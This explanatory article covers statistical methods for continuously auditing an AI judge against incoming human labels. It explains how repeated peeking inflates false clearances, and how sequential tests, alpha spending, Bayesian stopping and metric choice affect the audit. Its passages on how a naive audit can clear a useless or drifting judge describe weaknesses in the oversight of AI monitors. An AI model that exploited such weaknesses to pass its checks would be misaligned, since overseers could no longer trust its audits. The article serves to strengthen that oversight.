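# Anytime-valid auditing of a deployed AI judge against human labels as they arrive

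## The judge, the human labels and what an audit must decide

An AI judge is a model that decides, in place of a human reviewer, whether an output or an action is acceptable. Companies use judges to screen text before customers read it, to score chatbot answers, and to approve or block commands that software agents try to run. Judges make mistakes, so people keep checking a small share of the verdicts. Anytime-valid auditing is a set of statistical methods for comparing the judge with those people. The comparison can be repeated after every new human label, and the probability of a wrong conclusion still stays below a limit chosen at the start. The methods belong to sequential analysis, the branch of statistics for data that arrive one observation at a time.

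### What a judge does, and how little of it people check

At Netflix, a language model writes short notes explaining why a title was recommended to a viewer, and an AI judge checks each note before any viewer sees it (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*). If a note fails, the system returns it to the writing model with the judge's reason, up to three times, and drops it if it still fails. During online experiments, the pipeline produced hundreds of thousands of notes a week, and human raters labelled about 300.

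In coding tools, the judge approves or denies actions in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent may act freely. The judge reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls this arrangement "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the judge only answers requests that would otherwise have waited for a person.

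People check few of the judge's verdicts because checking is slow and expensive, and using a judge would save no work if people had to check every verdict. *Trust or Escalate* (2025), a paper on guaranteeing agreement between judges and people, starts with the example of evaluating one million pairs of model outputs, far more than human annotators could practically compare.

Human clicks on permission prompts can be too unreliable to use as labels in an audit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts. In Anthropic's test, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine prompts. Only 143 refused it, while the automatic check, which is the judge here, blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after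 50 or more prompts. The judge and the tester disagreed on 806 commands, and the judge was right on 800 of them. An audit that treated the testers' clicks as correct labels would count those 800 verdicts as errors and wrongly reject a good judge.

A usable label comes from someone with time to examine the output. Netflix has at least three raters read each sampled note and takes the majority verdict. Even careful reviewers differ, so *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends measuring how well experts agree with each other before measuring the judge against them. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, physicians reached agreement scores of only 0.57 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. A judge's low score on such material may simply reflect the difficulty of the task.

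### The stream, written as zeros and ones

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, describe a model of the stream that fits most deployments. Cases arrive one at a time, and the judge decides each one immediately. A random draw determines whether a person also reviews the case, and the known chance of a review is called the audit probability. Without a review, the human verdict stays unknown.

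A human label may arrive within hours, or after weeks if a specialist or a panel has to give it. The judge keeps issuing verdicts in the meantime, so the auditor always works with a sparse and slightly outdated record.

For each labelled case write X = 1 if the judge's verdict differs from the human label and X = 0 if the two agree. The disagreement rate p is the probability that X = 1, which for a quantity that can only be 0 or 1 is also its mean:

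p = P(X = 1) = E[X]

After n labels, the natural estimate of the disagreement rate is the average (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n, the number of disagreements divided by the number of labels. Gao and colleagues code agreement as 1 instead. They estimate one judge's agreement rate at about 0.62 on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, so its disagreement rate is about 0.38.

The coding turns a question about a language model into a question about the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1, which statisticians have good tools for. It does not depend on how the judge works. However, it does not distinguish between letting a bad case through and blocking a good one, since both count as 1.

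The plain average also requires every case to be equally likely to be audited. Netflix deliberately oversamples newer titles, so the share of disagreements in its weekly sample would not estimate the disagreement rate over all notes without a correction.

The running example is a judge that gives pass or fail verdicts. Its owners consider a disagreement rate of 5% acceptable and 10% unacceptable. Reviewers return 20 labels a day, which is an audit probability of 1% if the judge gives 2,000 verdicts a day. These disagreement rates suit a task with fairly clear rules, but no judge could meet them on a matter of taste, such as the preferences in Chatbot Arena.

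A day's twenty labels give little evidence about whether a judge is acceptable. An acceptable judge with a 5% disagreement rate averages one disagreement a day, and an unacceptable judge with a 10% rate averages two. But the acceptable judge has two or more disagreements on about 26% of days, and the unacceptable judge has none on about 12% of days.

### Tests, intervals and stopping rules

A hypothesis test checks whether the data would be surprising if a claim about the true rate, such as "the disagreement rate is at most 5%", were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) call a claim of this form one-sided in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings. They stress that the cut-off for surprise is part of the study design, so nobody may change it after seeing the data.

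Suppose the auditors wait ten days, collect 200 labels, and agree beforehand to reject the claim at 16 or more disagreements. A judge with a disagreement rate of exactly 5% averages 10 disagreements in 200 labels and reaches 16 about 4% of the time, so the rule carries a small, known risk of rejecting an acceptable judge.

A threshold without a number of labels gives no such assurance. The healthcare review suggests formally reviewing a judge once people override more than 15% of its verdicts. With 20 labels a day, a judge whose true override rate is 10% would exceed that threshold by chance on about 13% of days.

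A confidence interval gives a range of rates in place of a yes or no. Say the 200 labels contain 14 disagreements. The estimate is 7%, and the textbook 95% interval is

0.07 ± 1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 200)

or roughly 3.5% to 10.5%. Both 5% and 10% lie inside it, so these labels do not settle the question.

The 95% describes the method. If many teams each collected 200 labels and computed one interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the judge's true rate, provided that the formula's assumptions held. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies between 3.5% and 10.5%, because the true rate either is in that range or is not. Greenland and colleagues list reading the 95% as that probability among the common misinterpretations.

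A stopping rule determines, from the labels seen so far, when to stop and act. Two examples are "stop after 200 labels" and "stop on the first morning when the whole interval lies above 5%". Under the second rule, the day of the decision depends on the data. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) explain in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* that a fixed number of labels has to be chosen before anyone knows how many the question needs, so it can waste labels or run out before the evidence is conclusive. In the example, two or three days of labels would probably be enough to detect a judge that has started to disagree with people on 30% of cases, but a 200-label rule would leave it running until the tenth day.

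### Two errors, and who pays for them

A false alarm is declaring the judge bad when its disagreement rate is acceptable, and a false clearance is declaring it good when the rate is unacceptable. A judge with a 7% disagreement rate falls between the acceptable and unacceptable rates, so neither verdict on it counts as an error.

An audit that raises no alarm has not cleared the judge. Fifteen disagreements in 200 labels fall below the cut-off of 16, so they raise no alarm, but a judge with a true disagreement rate of 10% produces 15 or fewer about 14% of the time. Greenland and colleagues point out that data which fail to contradict a claim may fit many other claims equally well. To clear a judge, the auditor has to test the opposite claim, that the disagreement rate is at least 10%, and find few enough disagreements to make it hard to believe.

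False alarms mainly hurt the team that runs the judge. The team pulls a sound judge out of service, sends its cases to people who are already short of time, or retrains a model that didn't need it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, warn that needless alarms cause delays and can substantially raise the cost of a deployment. After several false alarms, the team will probably take the next alarm less seriously.

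A false clearance mostly harms other people, such as the viewer who reads a misleading note or the user whose files an agent deletes. At 2,000 verdicts a day, a human reviewer would reject 100 more verdicts each day from a judge with a 10% disagreement rate than from one with a 5% rate, for as long as the clearance stands.

The harm from a false clearance depends on the direction of the judge's mistakes. When Kong and colleagues tuned Netflix's judge, they gave three times as much weight to catching bad notes as to passing good ones, because the system can rewrite or drop a rejected note but cannot recall one that a viewer has read. That weighting applies to the judge's mistakes on single cases, but it suggests why the owners of such a judge might accept more false alarms from an audit in exchange for fewer false clearances. If a judge errs by blocking harmless actions, a false clearance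 mostly wastes time.

### Why one validation before launch is not enough

Many teams check a judge only once. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Experts rate a convenience sample (whatever cases are at hand), somebody compares their ratings with the judge's, and if agreement passes a threshold, the judge works alone from then on. But good agreement on one set of questions is weak evidence of good agreement on the next. The article cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the same task, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

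*Trust or Escalate* describes a more careful one-off validation, in which the judge answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold chosen using a small calibration set of human labels. On a summarisation task with a target of 90% agreement, the method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs. However, each run randomly split the same data into calibration and test cases, so the two sets were similar by construction. Cases in a live stream may differ from those used for calibration.

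First, the cases a judge scores can change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term judge drift for a fixed judge's loss of agreement with people as the stream changes around it. They built streams of 500 chatbot exchanges in which the mix of human scores shifted abruptly after the 214th. On a five-point scale, one version of their judge had a median error of 0.38 points over the 51 exchanges before the shift and 0.67 over the 51 after it, with the same prompt throughout. The shift was artificial and the streams were short, but the result isolates the effect of changing cases well.

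Over the same stretch, another version of the judge improved from 0.73 to 0.59. A change in the cases can therefore worsen a judge's performance, leave it unchanged or improve it. For this reason, Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should be triggered by a rise in the error rate beyond a tolerance fixed in advance, and not by changes in the data that leave performance intact. For a judge, this means monitoring the disagreement rate.

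The judge can change too. Most teams use it through a provider's API, and the provider may replace the underlying model without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this problem.

Human standards also change. Netflix's weekly review kept finding failures that the written criteria had missed, such as notes comparing two stand-up specials with the same tags but very different cultural settings. When a pattern recurs, experts rewrite the raters' guidelines and the company retunes the judge to match. Until it does, a judge that correctly applies the old guidelines will disagree with raters who follow the new ones.

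How fast agreement decays is much less certain. In a five-week test by Kong and colleagues, the judge stayed within the range of the human raters every week and needed no retuning, although they write that a judge well aligned at launch "will not stay aligned". Five weeks is short, and they make no claim about periods of a year. The reason to keep auditing is that nobody can tell in advance which judge will stay aligned.

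### Alarm, clear, keep going

An audit can return one of three verdicts at any moment. *Alarm* means the labels are hard to reconcile with an acceptable disagreement rate, and *clear* means they are hard to reconcile with an unacceptable one. *Keep going* means neither is true yet, so the audit continues and the reviewers keep labelling.

With 200 labels, the two tests above raise the alarm if there are 16 or more disagreements and clear the judge if there are 12 or fewer. If there are 13 to 15, the audit needs more labels. The probability of each verdict can be calculated from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of any number of disagreements in a fixed number of independent cases.

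| Disagreements in 200 labels | Verdict | Chance if the true rate is 5% | Chance if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | Clear | 80% | 3% (false clearance) |
| 13 to 15 | Keep going | 16% | 11% |
| 16 or more | Alarm | 4% (false alarm) | 86% |

Both error rates stay under 5%, and the audit reaches the right verdict at least 80% of the time. These percentages hold for a single look at the end of day ten, but a team that receives 20 new labels a day will want to look every day.

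## Why repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval misleads

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate if the team fixes the number of labels in advance. A team that recomputes the interval as labels arrive, and acts the first time it looks good, runs some of that risk again at every look. In the running example, the chance of clearing a judge with a 10% disagreement rate within 200 labels rises from about 3% with one look to about 16.5% with a look after every label.

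### How the chance of a false clearance grows

Suppose the judge's true disagreement rate is exactly 10%. After each label, the team computes the exact one-sided 95% upper limit, which is the highest disagreement rate that would still produce so few disagreements at least 5% of the time. The team clears the judge as soon as this limit falls below 10%.

If a judge's true disagreement rate is 10%, the probability of no disagreements in the first n labels is 0.9ⁿ. That is 5.2% for 28 labels and 4.7% for 29, so the team can first clear the judge at label 29. With one disagreement, the team can first clear it at label 46, and with two, at label 61. The chance of a wrong clearance adds up as follows.

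1. At label 29 the team clears the judge if there has been no disagreement. The probability is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%.
2. At label 46 the team clears the judge if there has been exactly one disagreement. It must lie among the first 29 labels, because otherwise the team would have stopped at label 29. The probability is 29 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵, or 2.5%, which brings the total to 7.2%.
3. At label 61 the team clears the judge if there have been exactly two. Both must lie among the first 46 labels, and at least one among the first 29. Of the 1,035 pairs of positions in the first 46 labels, 136 fall entirely after label 29, which leaves 899. The probability is 899 × 0.1² × 0.9⁵⁹, or 1.8%, and the total is 9.0%.

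Each of these tests, taken alone, would pass the bad judge less than 5% of the time. The chance of at most one disagreement in 46 labels is 4.8%, and the chance of at most two in 61 labels is 4.9%. The overall chance of passing is higher because the same judge gets several chances. Another chance at label 76, with at most three disagreements, raises the total to 10.3% before the end of the fourth day.

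The same count, carried on to the end of day ten, shows how much depends on the frequency of looking:

| When the team computes the limit | Chance of clearing a 10% judge within 200 labels |
|---|---|
| Once, at label 200 | 3.2% |
| Every evening, after 20 new labels | 9.7% |
| After every label | 16.5% |

A worse judge is less likely to pass by chance. The chance of a clean run of 29 labels is 4.7% at a true rate of 10%, but 2.5% at 12%. The 10% judge is therefore the worst case among the unacceptable ones, and an error guarantee has to hold for it.

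False alarms increase in the same way when a team repeatedly tests whether the rate is above 5%. A rolling z-test on judge scores had a false-alarm rate of 75% (see the section on telling a changed judge from changed cases).

### The 1969 figures, and what they do to A/B tests

*Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, 1969) calculates how much repeated testing inflates the error rate. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives these results for tests at the 5% level with equally spaced looks. The table adds the value for ten looks from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978). Its last column shows what the error rate would be if every look used a separate batch of data.

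| Looks | Chance of at least one false rejection, accumulating data | Separate batches, 1 − 0.95ᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | almost 100% |

These figures are for two-sided tests on normally distributed data, so they do not carry over exactly to a one-sided test on zeros and ones. For a fair coin tested after each of 150 flips, the chance of at least one significant result is about 26%. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduced this figure with 10,000 simulated sequences. It is lower partly because exact tests on small counts are conservative. Even five heads in a row are not significant at the two-sided 5% level.

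McPherson repeated the warning for doctors in a 1974 note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, showing that checking the data ten times without correction raises a 5% error rate to nearly 20%.

The figures for accumulating data lie below 1 − 0.95ᵗ because successive looks mostly examine the same labels. Of the 200 labels available on day ten, the team already had 180 on day nine. The correlation between the test statistics after m and n labels, with m smaller than n, is √(m/n). It is 0.71 between days one and two, 0.95 between days nine and ten, and 0.995 between days 99 and 100. A judge that fails to look good on day 99 will hardly ever look good on day 100 by chance. The chance of at least one error therefore grows mainly as the number of labels multiplies, say from 100 to 200 and then to 400, and each extra look adds less than the one before.

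Those small additions never stop, however. Write D for the number of disagreements after n labels. For the 10% judge, the usual test statistic is

Z = (D − 0.1n) / √(0.09n)

and, in the normal approximation, the team clears the judge when Z falls below −1.645. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about sums of independent observations, gives the size of the largest swings of Z. They come close to √(2 ln ln n) in both directions again and again, however long the stream runs. This quantity grows very slowly, from about 1.8 at 200 labels to 2.4 at 100 million, but it has no upper bound. Z will therefore pass any fixed cut-off sooner or later. A team that never stops looking is certain to clear a judge whose rate is exactly 10%.

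Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, measured how false positives accumulate with repeated testing in simulated surveys where no effect existed. They tested after every ten respondents, starting at 100. By 2,500 respondents, ordinary p-values had produced a false positive in about 35% of the simulations. In a longer simulation, the rate passed 90% by 100 million respondents. The rate for their anytime-valid test stayed below 5% throughout on the same kind of data.

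Web companies ran into this problem in A/B tests, which show two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and compare the results. Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, warned that testing software displayed significance levels that assumed a fixed sample size, even though users were watching the results come in. Miller advised choosing the sample size first and not peeking. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, show a dashboard from a test of two identical versions, where the "chance to beat baseline" still climbed past 95% at one point. They report that at 10,000 samples the error rate can be more than double its stated value.

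Unlike Miller, Johari and colleagues argued that users are right to want to act on data as it arrives, and that the statistics should change to allow it. The same argument applies to auditing a deployed judge.

### Stopping on good news makes the judge look better than it is

Early stopping also distorts the agreement rate the team reports. A team that clears the judge at label 29 has seen no disagreements, so it reports 100% agreement when the true rate is 90%. A team that clears it at label 46 reports 97.8%, and one that clears it at label 61 reports 96.7%. Across the wrong clearances within 200 labels, the average reported agreement is 97%.

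Some of this error is selection, because only runs with unusually few disagreements lead to a clearance. But the bias remains when the average includes runs that end at label 200 without clearing the judge. The average estimate is then about 9.2%, for a judge whose true disagreement rate is 10%. This happens because an audit that starts with unusually few disagreements can stop early, which fixes its estimate at a low value, while one that starts with unusually many continues, and later labels pull its estimate back towards the true rate.

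A good judge's agreement rate can also be overstated. A judge that disagrees with human labels 5% of the time has a 23% chance of matching 29 labels in a row. The audit would be right to clear this judge, but the reported 100% agreement would be too high, and anyone who later compares the judge with that figure will think it has declined.

Stopping when the interval is narrow enough has a similar flaw for zeros and ones, even though the team isn't waiting for a particular answer. The textbook half-width, 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) for an estimated rate p̂, shrinks as p̂ approaches zero, so runs that happen to have few disagreements reach the target width sooner. After 29 labels with no disagreement, the formula gives a width of zero. Zhou, Ye and colleagues point out in *CELEUS* that existing methods for evaluating language models keep updating an interval until it reaches a target width, and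 that the interval may then fail to have its stated 95% coverage.

A test that controls the error rate under repeated looks does not necessarily remove the bias in the estimate. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) compared several stopping methods in simulations. Confidence sequences, which stay valid at every look, were competitive in power and stopping time but had a substantially higher mean squared error than the Bayesian methods. This was because the Bayesian methods pull the estimate towards values that earlier experiments make plausible, while the others report the raw average. The paper notes that anyone could apply the same correction after a non-Bayesian test. An audit team could more simply label a fresh batch after the clearance, with its size set beforehand, and report the agreement rate from that batch alone.

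### Sharing out the error over planned looks

The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to use a stricter test at each look. If the team plans ten looks and tests at 0.5% each time, the total error probability cannot exceed 5%, however the looks depend on one another. On day ten of the example, the team can then clear the judge with at most 9 disagreements in 200 labels, where a single planned look would allow 12. A judge with a true disagreement rate of 5% meets the stricter limit on that day only 45% of the time, compared with 80% for the single look. Some good judges will have passed on an earlier day, but the loss is still considerable.

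The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary because it ignores the overlap in data between looks, which group-sequential designs take into account. In these designs, researchers fix the number of groups of patients or labels in advance, analyse the data after each group, and choose the cut-offs so that the total error is exactly 5%. Pocock's version uses the same level at every look, which is 2.94% for two looks, 1.58% for five and 1.06% for ten.

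Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had examined their results before the trial ended. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule. Pocock also reanalysed a lymphoma trial as if its organisers had planned five looks. At the last look, the difference between the two drug combinations was significant at 5% but not at 1.58%, the threshold for each of five looks. A result that would have counted as a finding in a fixed-size trial was therefore "interesting but inconclusive".

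The O'Brien–Fleming design is very strict at early looks and keeps most of the allowed false-positive probability for the end. For three looks, *Sequential Analysis* gives cut-offs of 3.47, 2.45 and 2.00 standard errors, compared with 2.29 at every look in Pocock's design and 1.96 for a single test. The last cut-off is almost the same as for a fixed-size test, but the trial will stop early only if the effect is very large. In an audit, the team would have to wait a long time before it could clear a good judge.

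These designs require the team to fix the number and timing of the looks. Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed the requirement in 1983 with alpha spending, where alpha is the total error allowed. The team chooses a function that says how much of the error it may have used up by each point. Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, give the version that resembles Pocock's design:

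α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here t is the share of the planned data that has arrived. With a plan for 200 labels and a total error of 5%, the team can use up to 0.8% by 20 labels, 3.1% by 100 and the full 5% by 200. It can check the results on any day and calculate the cut-off from the error that has become available since the last check.

Alpha spending has two conditions that would be hard to meet in a running audit. First, the timing of the looks must not depend on the results, so a team can't schedule an extra look because Tuesday's labels contained several disagreements. Second, the method needs a planned maximum number of labels, because t is undefined without one. An audit of a judge in daily use has no natural last label, and a team that reaches a planned maximum of 200 without a verdict has no allowed error left for a look at the 201st. Recalculation can correct for a small, accidental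 overrun, such as 206 observations instead of the planned 198, but it can't extend a ten-day plan indefinitely.

Armitage recalled in an interview (*The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, 2013) that he made no attempt to apply a strict sequential plan on most trial-monitoring committees, largely because nobody could predict the pattern of analyses. Confidence sequences, covered in a later section, need neither a schedule of analyses nor a planned last one. Their drawback is lower power. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) states that at a sample size fixed in advance, a test that allows for every possible stopping time can never be more powerful than the best test designed for that size, and in practice it is less powerful.

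### Whether Bayesian methods make the problem disappear

Many Bayesian statisticians reject the idea that repeated looks at the data require a correction. In a 1963 review of Armitage's book on sequential trials, the statistician Frank Anscombe wrote that "Sequential analysis is a hoax". He thought the conclusion should depend on the observed data, not on what the experimenter would have done had the data been different. Armitage replied that researchers' prior beliefs are usually vague, and doubted that science would gain from putting numbers on them. In the blog post that warns about peeking, Miller also wrote that a Bayesian experiment can stop at any time.

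A Bayesian analysis starts with the prior odds, the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of another before any data. It multiplies them by the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second, to get the posterior odds. Suppose the judge's disagreement rate is either 5% or 10%, with even prior odds. Each agreement multiplies the odds in favour of 5% by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and each disagreement halves them. After 29 agreements in a row, the odds are only 4.8 to 1. The team would need 55 in a row to reach 19 to 1, a posterior probability of 95%.

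Deng, Lu and Chen (2016) proved in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* that such odds remain valid under any stopping rule that uses only past data. In the example, a sequence of labels with a Bayes factor of 19 is 19 times as common among 5% judges as among 10% judges. Because the stopping rule depends only on the sequence, it ends the audit at the same label for both kinds of judge, and the ratio stays 19 to 1. If half of all audited judges are good and half are bad, about one in twenty of those a team clears at these odds will be bad.

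That describes the share of clearances that are wrong, but it does not limit the chance that a particular bad judge gets cleared. Deng and colleagues show the difference in a simulation of 100,000 experiments, half of them with no real effect. When they stopped each experiment once the odds reached 9 to 1, instead of waiting for all 100 observations, the false-positive rate among experiments with no effect rose from 1.8% to 6.0%. The share of positive results that were false rose from 3.7% to 9%, still within the 10% that the odds imply.

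The guarantee also depends on the prior being right. If nine in ten audited judges were bad, a Bayes factor of 19 in a judge's favor would leave odds of 19 to 9 that it was good, so about a third of the cleared judges would be bad. A team that assumed even prior odds would still believe that only 5% were bad.

Many analysts use a default prior that nobody believes, which here usually treats every disagreement rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. A team with this prior might clear the judge once the posterior probability of a rate below 10% reaches 95%. The judge would then be cleared at label 28 with no disagreements, at label 45 with one and at label 60 with two. This rule is the exact confidence limit from the start of this section, shifted by one label, and its error grows with repeated checks in the same way. *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*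 (Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing for normally distributed data. With a completely flat prior, the posterior probability equals one minus the one-sided p-value, so the Bayesian and ordinary tests stop at the same time.

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, trace much of the dispute to this gap between beliefs and defaults. Simulations that show no harm from optional stopping draw the true effect from the same prior that the analysis uses. The results are then correct on average over that prior, but they can be badly off for a particular true value. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that only someone whose prior represents real beliefs, to the point of being willing to bet on them, can fully ignore the stopping rule. Massonnaud and colleagues add that disagreements about the prior matter more as the number of looks grows.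 For an audit this is a practical difficulty, because the team that built the judge and the people it affects may start from very different beliefs about it.

Some Bayes factors also control the ordinary error rate. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that they do so when the tested hypothesis is a single value, such as a rate of exactly 10%, and the prior does not depend on the sample size. This control can fail when the hypothesis covers a range of values. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) summarises coin-flip simulations by the psychologist John Kruschke in which the false rejection rate levelled off at just over 20% when a Bayes factor decided when to stop, but rose towards 100% with repeated significance tests.

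No version of the theorem covers choosing among results afterwards. Deng and colleagues give the example of a team that keeps modifying and retesting a feature until one test succeeds, then counts only that test. Retuning a judge after each failed audit and reporting only the audit it passed would be the same mistake.

According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on Bayesian drug trials asks sponsors to simulate how often their stopping rules would lead to wrong conclusions and, where appropriate, to adjust the rules to meet the traditional error rate. Sponsors may skip that adjustment in specific contexts if the agency agrees beforehand and they justify the design with Bayesian measures across a wide range of scenarios.

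## Fixing the measure, the bar and the error budget in advance

An audit's error guarantee applies to one claim, such as "the disagreement rate is at most 5%", and to the error probability the team allowed for it. The team therefore has to write down, before the first label arrives, what it will measure, which values are acceptable and unacceptable, and how much risk of each error it accepts. If it makes these choices after seeing labels, it can easily choose, without meaning to, whatever gives the answer it hoped for.

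### Which disagreements to count

Suppose human reviewers would reject 20 of every 1,000 cases as violations. A judge that approves everything produces this table:

| | Human accepts | Human rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 980 | 20 |
| Judge rejects | 0 | 0 |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are violations. A judge that approves every case without examining it disagrees with people on only 2% of them, so it would pass an audit that allows up to 5% disagreement. A second judge that catches 18 of the 20 violations but also rejects 49 of the 980 good cases is far more useful, yet it would fail the same audit because its disagreement rate is 5.1%.

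| Measure | Approves everything | Catches 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall disagreement | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| Missed violations, as a share of cases people reject | 100% | 10% |
| Wrongful rejections, as a share of cases people accept | 0% | 5% |
| Cost-weighted loss, with a miss costing three times as much | 0.020 | 0.018 |

The miss rate and the wrongful-rejection rate are each a mean of zeros and ones over the cases with one kind of human verdict, so the sequential tools for a disagreement rate also work for them. Kong and colleagues track both at Netflix, along with the share of bad notes that the judge rejects for the same reason as the human rater. They need this third measure because a correct rejection with a wrong reason would misdirect the writing model's revision.

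Labels for the miss rate arrive slowly when violations are rare. At 20 labels a day and 2% violations, reviewers find one violation every two and a half days. Even a single test at the 5% level needs 29 violations with no misses to rule out a 10% miss rate, and collecting them would take more than ten weeks. Netflix's benchmark avoids the shortage by including about 54% failed notes, a much higher share than occurs in practice. Kong and colleagues caution that its scores measure agreement on a balanced, difficult set, not the rate of defects in live traffic.

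A weighted loss combines both kinds of error in one number. Each label gets 0 for agreement, 1 for a missed violation and a smaller value, here 1/3, for a wrongful rejection. The loss stays between 0 and 1, and Podkopaev and Ramdas show that their monitoring method works for any bounded loss. However, the second judge comes out ahead only if a miss is weighted more than 49/18, or about 2.7, times as heavily as a wrongful rejection, so a team that sets the weight after seeing the table can make either judge win.

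Overall disagreement is a reasonable measure when both human verdicts are common. If people reject about 30% of cases in the running example, a judge that approves everything disagrees with them about 30% of the time and fails the audit quickly.

### Cohen's kappa, and why the standard tools do not fit it

Many evaluations of judges report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. *Beyond kappa* gives the definition in terms of observed agreement pₒ and expected agreement pₑ, which is the agreement two raters would reach if their verdicts were unrelated:

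κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

For the judge that catches 18 of 20 violations, pₒ is 0.949. People accept 98% of cases and the judge approves 93.3%, so pₑ = 0.98 × 0.933 + 0.02 × 0.067 = 0.916. Kappa is then 0.033/0.084, or about 0.40. For the judge that approves everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.98, so kappa is 0.

Kappa detects the useless judge, but it also depends heavily on how common each verdict is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because 52 of the 53 shared verdicts were "yes". When the article changed the shared verdicts to 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77 with the same agreement. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even fall below zero despite high agreement when the table is very unbalanced.

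This makes kappa a poor bar for a live stream, because kappa can rise sharply when the judge has not changed. If violations rose from 2% to 50% of cases while the second judge kept its 10% miss rate and 5% wrongful-rejection rate, its kappa would rise from 0.40 to 0.85, even though its overall agreement would fall from 94.9% to 92.5%.

Kappa also doesn't fit the standard sequential tools, which test the mean of fixed values between 0 and 1, one from each label. It can't be split into such values because pₑ multiplies two averages, and every new label changes both. Averaging daily kappas doesn't work either. With 2% violations and 20 labels a day, about two days in three have no violations, and if the judge approves all 20 items on such a day, kappa is 0/0, which is undefined.

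The simplest remedy is to track the miss rate and the wrongful-rejection rate instead. A team that has to report kappa can get a valid range from the four cells of the table. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, give a test for any proposed set of cell probabilities θ₁ to θ₄. With counts a, b, c and d adding up to n, and a uniform prior, the odds against the proposal are

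O = 6 × a! b! c! d! / (n + 3)! ÷ (θ₁ᵃ θ₂ᵇ θ₃ᶜ θ₄ᵈ)

The team keeps every proposal with odds below 20. If the true cell probabilities are constant over time, then with 95% probability they stay among the kept proposals after every label. The lowest and highest kappa among the kept proposals therefore bound the true kappa at every look.

Suppose 200 labels contain 134 shared approvals, 56 shared rejections, 6 wrongful rejections and 4 misses. Kappa is 0.88, and the range runs from roughly 0.64 to 0.98. An ordinary interval for a single look would be about 0.81 to 0.95. The range is wider because it allows for repeated looks and covers all four cells at once.

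*Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2022) gives intervals for the difference, ratio or odds ratio between two rates, such as the miss rates in two topics. For judges that give scores, *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues) studies the intraclass correlation, another agreement measure that is not a simple mean. It derives a bound on how many human labels are needed to estimate this correlation. The bound helps with planning, but it is not enough by itself to make repeated checks valid as labels arrive.

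### A fixed bar or a launch-time baseline

The bar can be a fixed number or the judge's rate at launch plus a tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow both. Their examples are a warning when accuracy drops below 80% and a warning when it drops 5% below its starting level. They also allow a proportional tolerance, such as a rate 20% higher than at launch.

A baseline measured at launch suits tasks where nobody knows what disagreement rate to expect, but it is only an estimate. If 200 launch labels contain 10 disagreements, the estimated rate is 5%, with an upper limit of about 9%. Podkopaev and Ramdas count this uncertainty against the error budget, typically giving half to the launch estimate and half to the live data. With a total error budget of 5% and a tolerance of two percentage points, the alarm would sound only on evidence that the live rate exceeds about 11%. With 50 disagreements in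 1,000 launch labels, that threshold falls to about 8.5%. The section on confidence sequences describes the alarm.

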